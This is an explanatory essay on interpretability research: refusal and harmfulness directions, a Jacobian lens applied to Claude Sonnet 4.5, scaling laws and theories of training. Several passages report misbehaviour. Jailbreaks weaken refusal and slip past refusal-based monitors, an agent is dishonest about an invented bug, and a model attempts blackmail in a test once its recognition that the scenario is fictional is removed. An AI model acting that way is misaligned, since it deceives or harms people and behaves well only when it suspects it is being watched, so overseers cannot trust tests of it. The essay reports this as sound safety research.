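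In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. Researchers already knew the direction that made models refuse requests, and could easily have mislabelled it as representing harm. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse, but mostly left its classification unchanged. Some prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards worked by weakening refusal while the harmfulness reading stayed high. A monitor based on harmfulness could catch these prompts when one based on refusal would miss them.

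They distinguished the two explanations without tracing a circuit, using only a second question on which the explanations differed. Lower-level evidence becomes necessary when nobody can think of such a question, or when the answer depends on how the network computes a reading. For example, if the "malice" reading rises only because the model has detected certain words, an attacker could keep the reading low by avoiding them. Researchers could predict this if they knew which earlier activations produce the reading, but not from the direction alone.

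### Representations that a model can put into words

Representation engineers have to choose a trait before they can look for it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began instead with everything a model might say. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which small change to a layer's activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, either next or later in the text. The answer depends on the prompt, so they averaged over 1,000 prompts. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of a token is then

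score = (token's output weights) · J · (activations),

where J is the table of averaged slopes that links this layer to the last one. The tokens with the highest scores are words that the model is, on average, ready to use. The team called the method the Jacobian lens, and mostly applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, swapping in a random alternative gave the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

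The same swap can affect many kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words, and they failed more often when the original word had shown up only weakly in the lens.

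The researchers also tested whether these directions have a special role or whether any representation of a concept would do. They split each concept's activations into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part carried only about 6 or 7% of the variation. Yet when they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping the lens part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

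The model barely uses this part for other tasks. When it read a Spanish passage and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the team suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

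This leads to a high-level description in which a small, shared set of representations carries information for reports and flexible reasoning, while much routine processing goes on without it. The description also led to a prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to respond differently to interruptions should change its behavior even when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty at points where someone had interrupted a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on summaries of work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After they removed the directions for words like "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22.

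### What the comparison with the brain claims

The team compared these representations with the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes conscious of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The team claims that some of Claude's representations play a similar role. The model can report them, bring them up on request and use them in many tasks. Their capacity is also limited. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any time.

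Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a language model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Anthropic asked outside experts for their views, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. Both were impressed, but in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they noted that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes activations through its layers in one direction. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others added that a model may have no separate modules, in which case it is unclear what broadcasting information to every module would mean.

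The finding can hold without the comparison. Nanda, who also contributed to the commentary, replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way but expressed no strong opinion about the workspace. He also distinguished methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and placed the lens in the first group. The lens can show that "spider" is present and matters, but it reveals little about how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight.

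The lens also has only one direction per token, so an idea like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how the words relate. No one can interpret some of its readings, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks will depend on these representations. The description is short and has passed several intervention tests, but its range is still largely unknown.

Even so, the lens can reveal things that don't appear in a model's answers. In a fictional scenario that tempts an AI to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers removed the directions for those words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So it had behaved well partly because it recognised that the scenario was artificial. In most runs it still declined, often on ethical grounds.

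### Laws of training and scale

A still more distant view ignores what the activations represent and describes only totals and averages. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

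where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. A model with a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much computation to train, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At the lower loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14.4% instead of 13.6%. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes in how DeepMind had fitted the constants. Their corrected values give losses of about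 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower.

Another law concerns training. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like a parabola, and its sharpness, s, measures how quickly the slope changes. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5 and the steps keep growing. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here and would double if the learning rate were halved. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on all their examples at every step, the greatest sharpness in any direction often rises to about this boundary and stays near it, while the loss continues to fall unevenly.

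In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see such results as the beginnings of a "mechanics" of learning. They also cite simplified networks that can be solved exactly, calculations for infinitely wide networks, and patterns that recur across different architectures. They want a theory that follows from the equations of training, makes numerical predictions and states where it fails. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks, the ones researchers have explained best from their parts.

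The proposed theory would describe average results, and its proponents say it should not try to describe everything. A scaling law cannot distinguish two models with the same loss, even if one looks up its answers, as in a telephone directory, and the other calculates them. Rare behaviour also has little effect on the average loss that the law describes. If a model's loss rose from 2 to 7 on one text in a million, its average loss over texts of equal length would rise by only 0.000005, and the law would not reveal the problem with that text.

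A good forecast of a network's loss does not give a good forecast of each ability. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. But earlier models had become worse as they grew at a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Are the two kinds of study rivals?

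Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer top-down work partly because a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so they argue that the organisation of the parts must matter more than any single part. This is a fair reason not to explain a behaviour by one unit, but top-down experiments face the same difficulty. When Gurnee and colleagues changed only the part of a concept outside the lens directions, the answer still switched in 28% of trials. Later layers had mostly rebuilt the concept in the lens directions, and when the team prevented this, the switch rate fell to 6%.

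Their strongest objection to mechanistic explanations is that compression loses the rare cases, but this applies even more to a trait direction. A direction is only a few thousand numbers, so it leaves out far more than a circuit diagram does, and the tests of steering found failures that were not rare. Speed is a better reason to try top-down methods first. Finding a direction takes minutes, while tracing a single prompt can take hours.

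Researchers who favour one approach often also use the other. Holtzman and Tan call prompting and mechanistic interpretability complementary, and Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. In June 2025 a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment. They found a feature that became more active after the training that caused the misalignment, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting the feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. This supported the idea of a malicious character without relying on prompts written to produce one.

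Each approach can miss something, as studies of line breaks show. The mechanistic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model tracks the number of characters on a line as a position along a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. Someone relying only on the lens would have concluded that the model wasn't counting. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model uses the count in one form to format text and in another to talk about it, which the curve alone would not have revealed.
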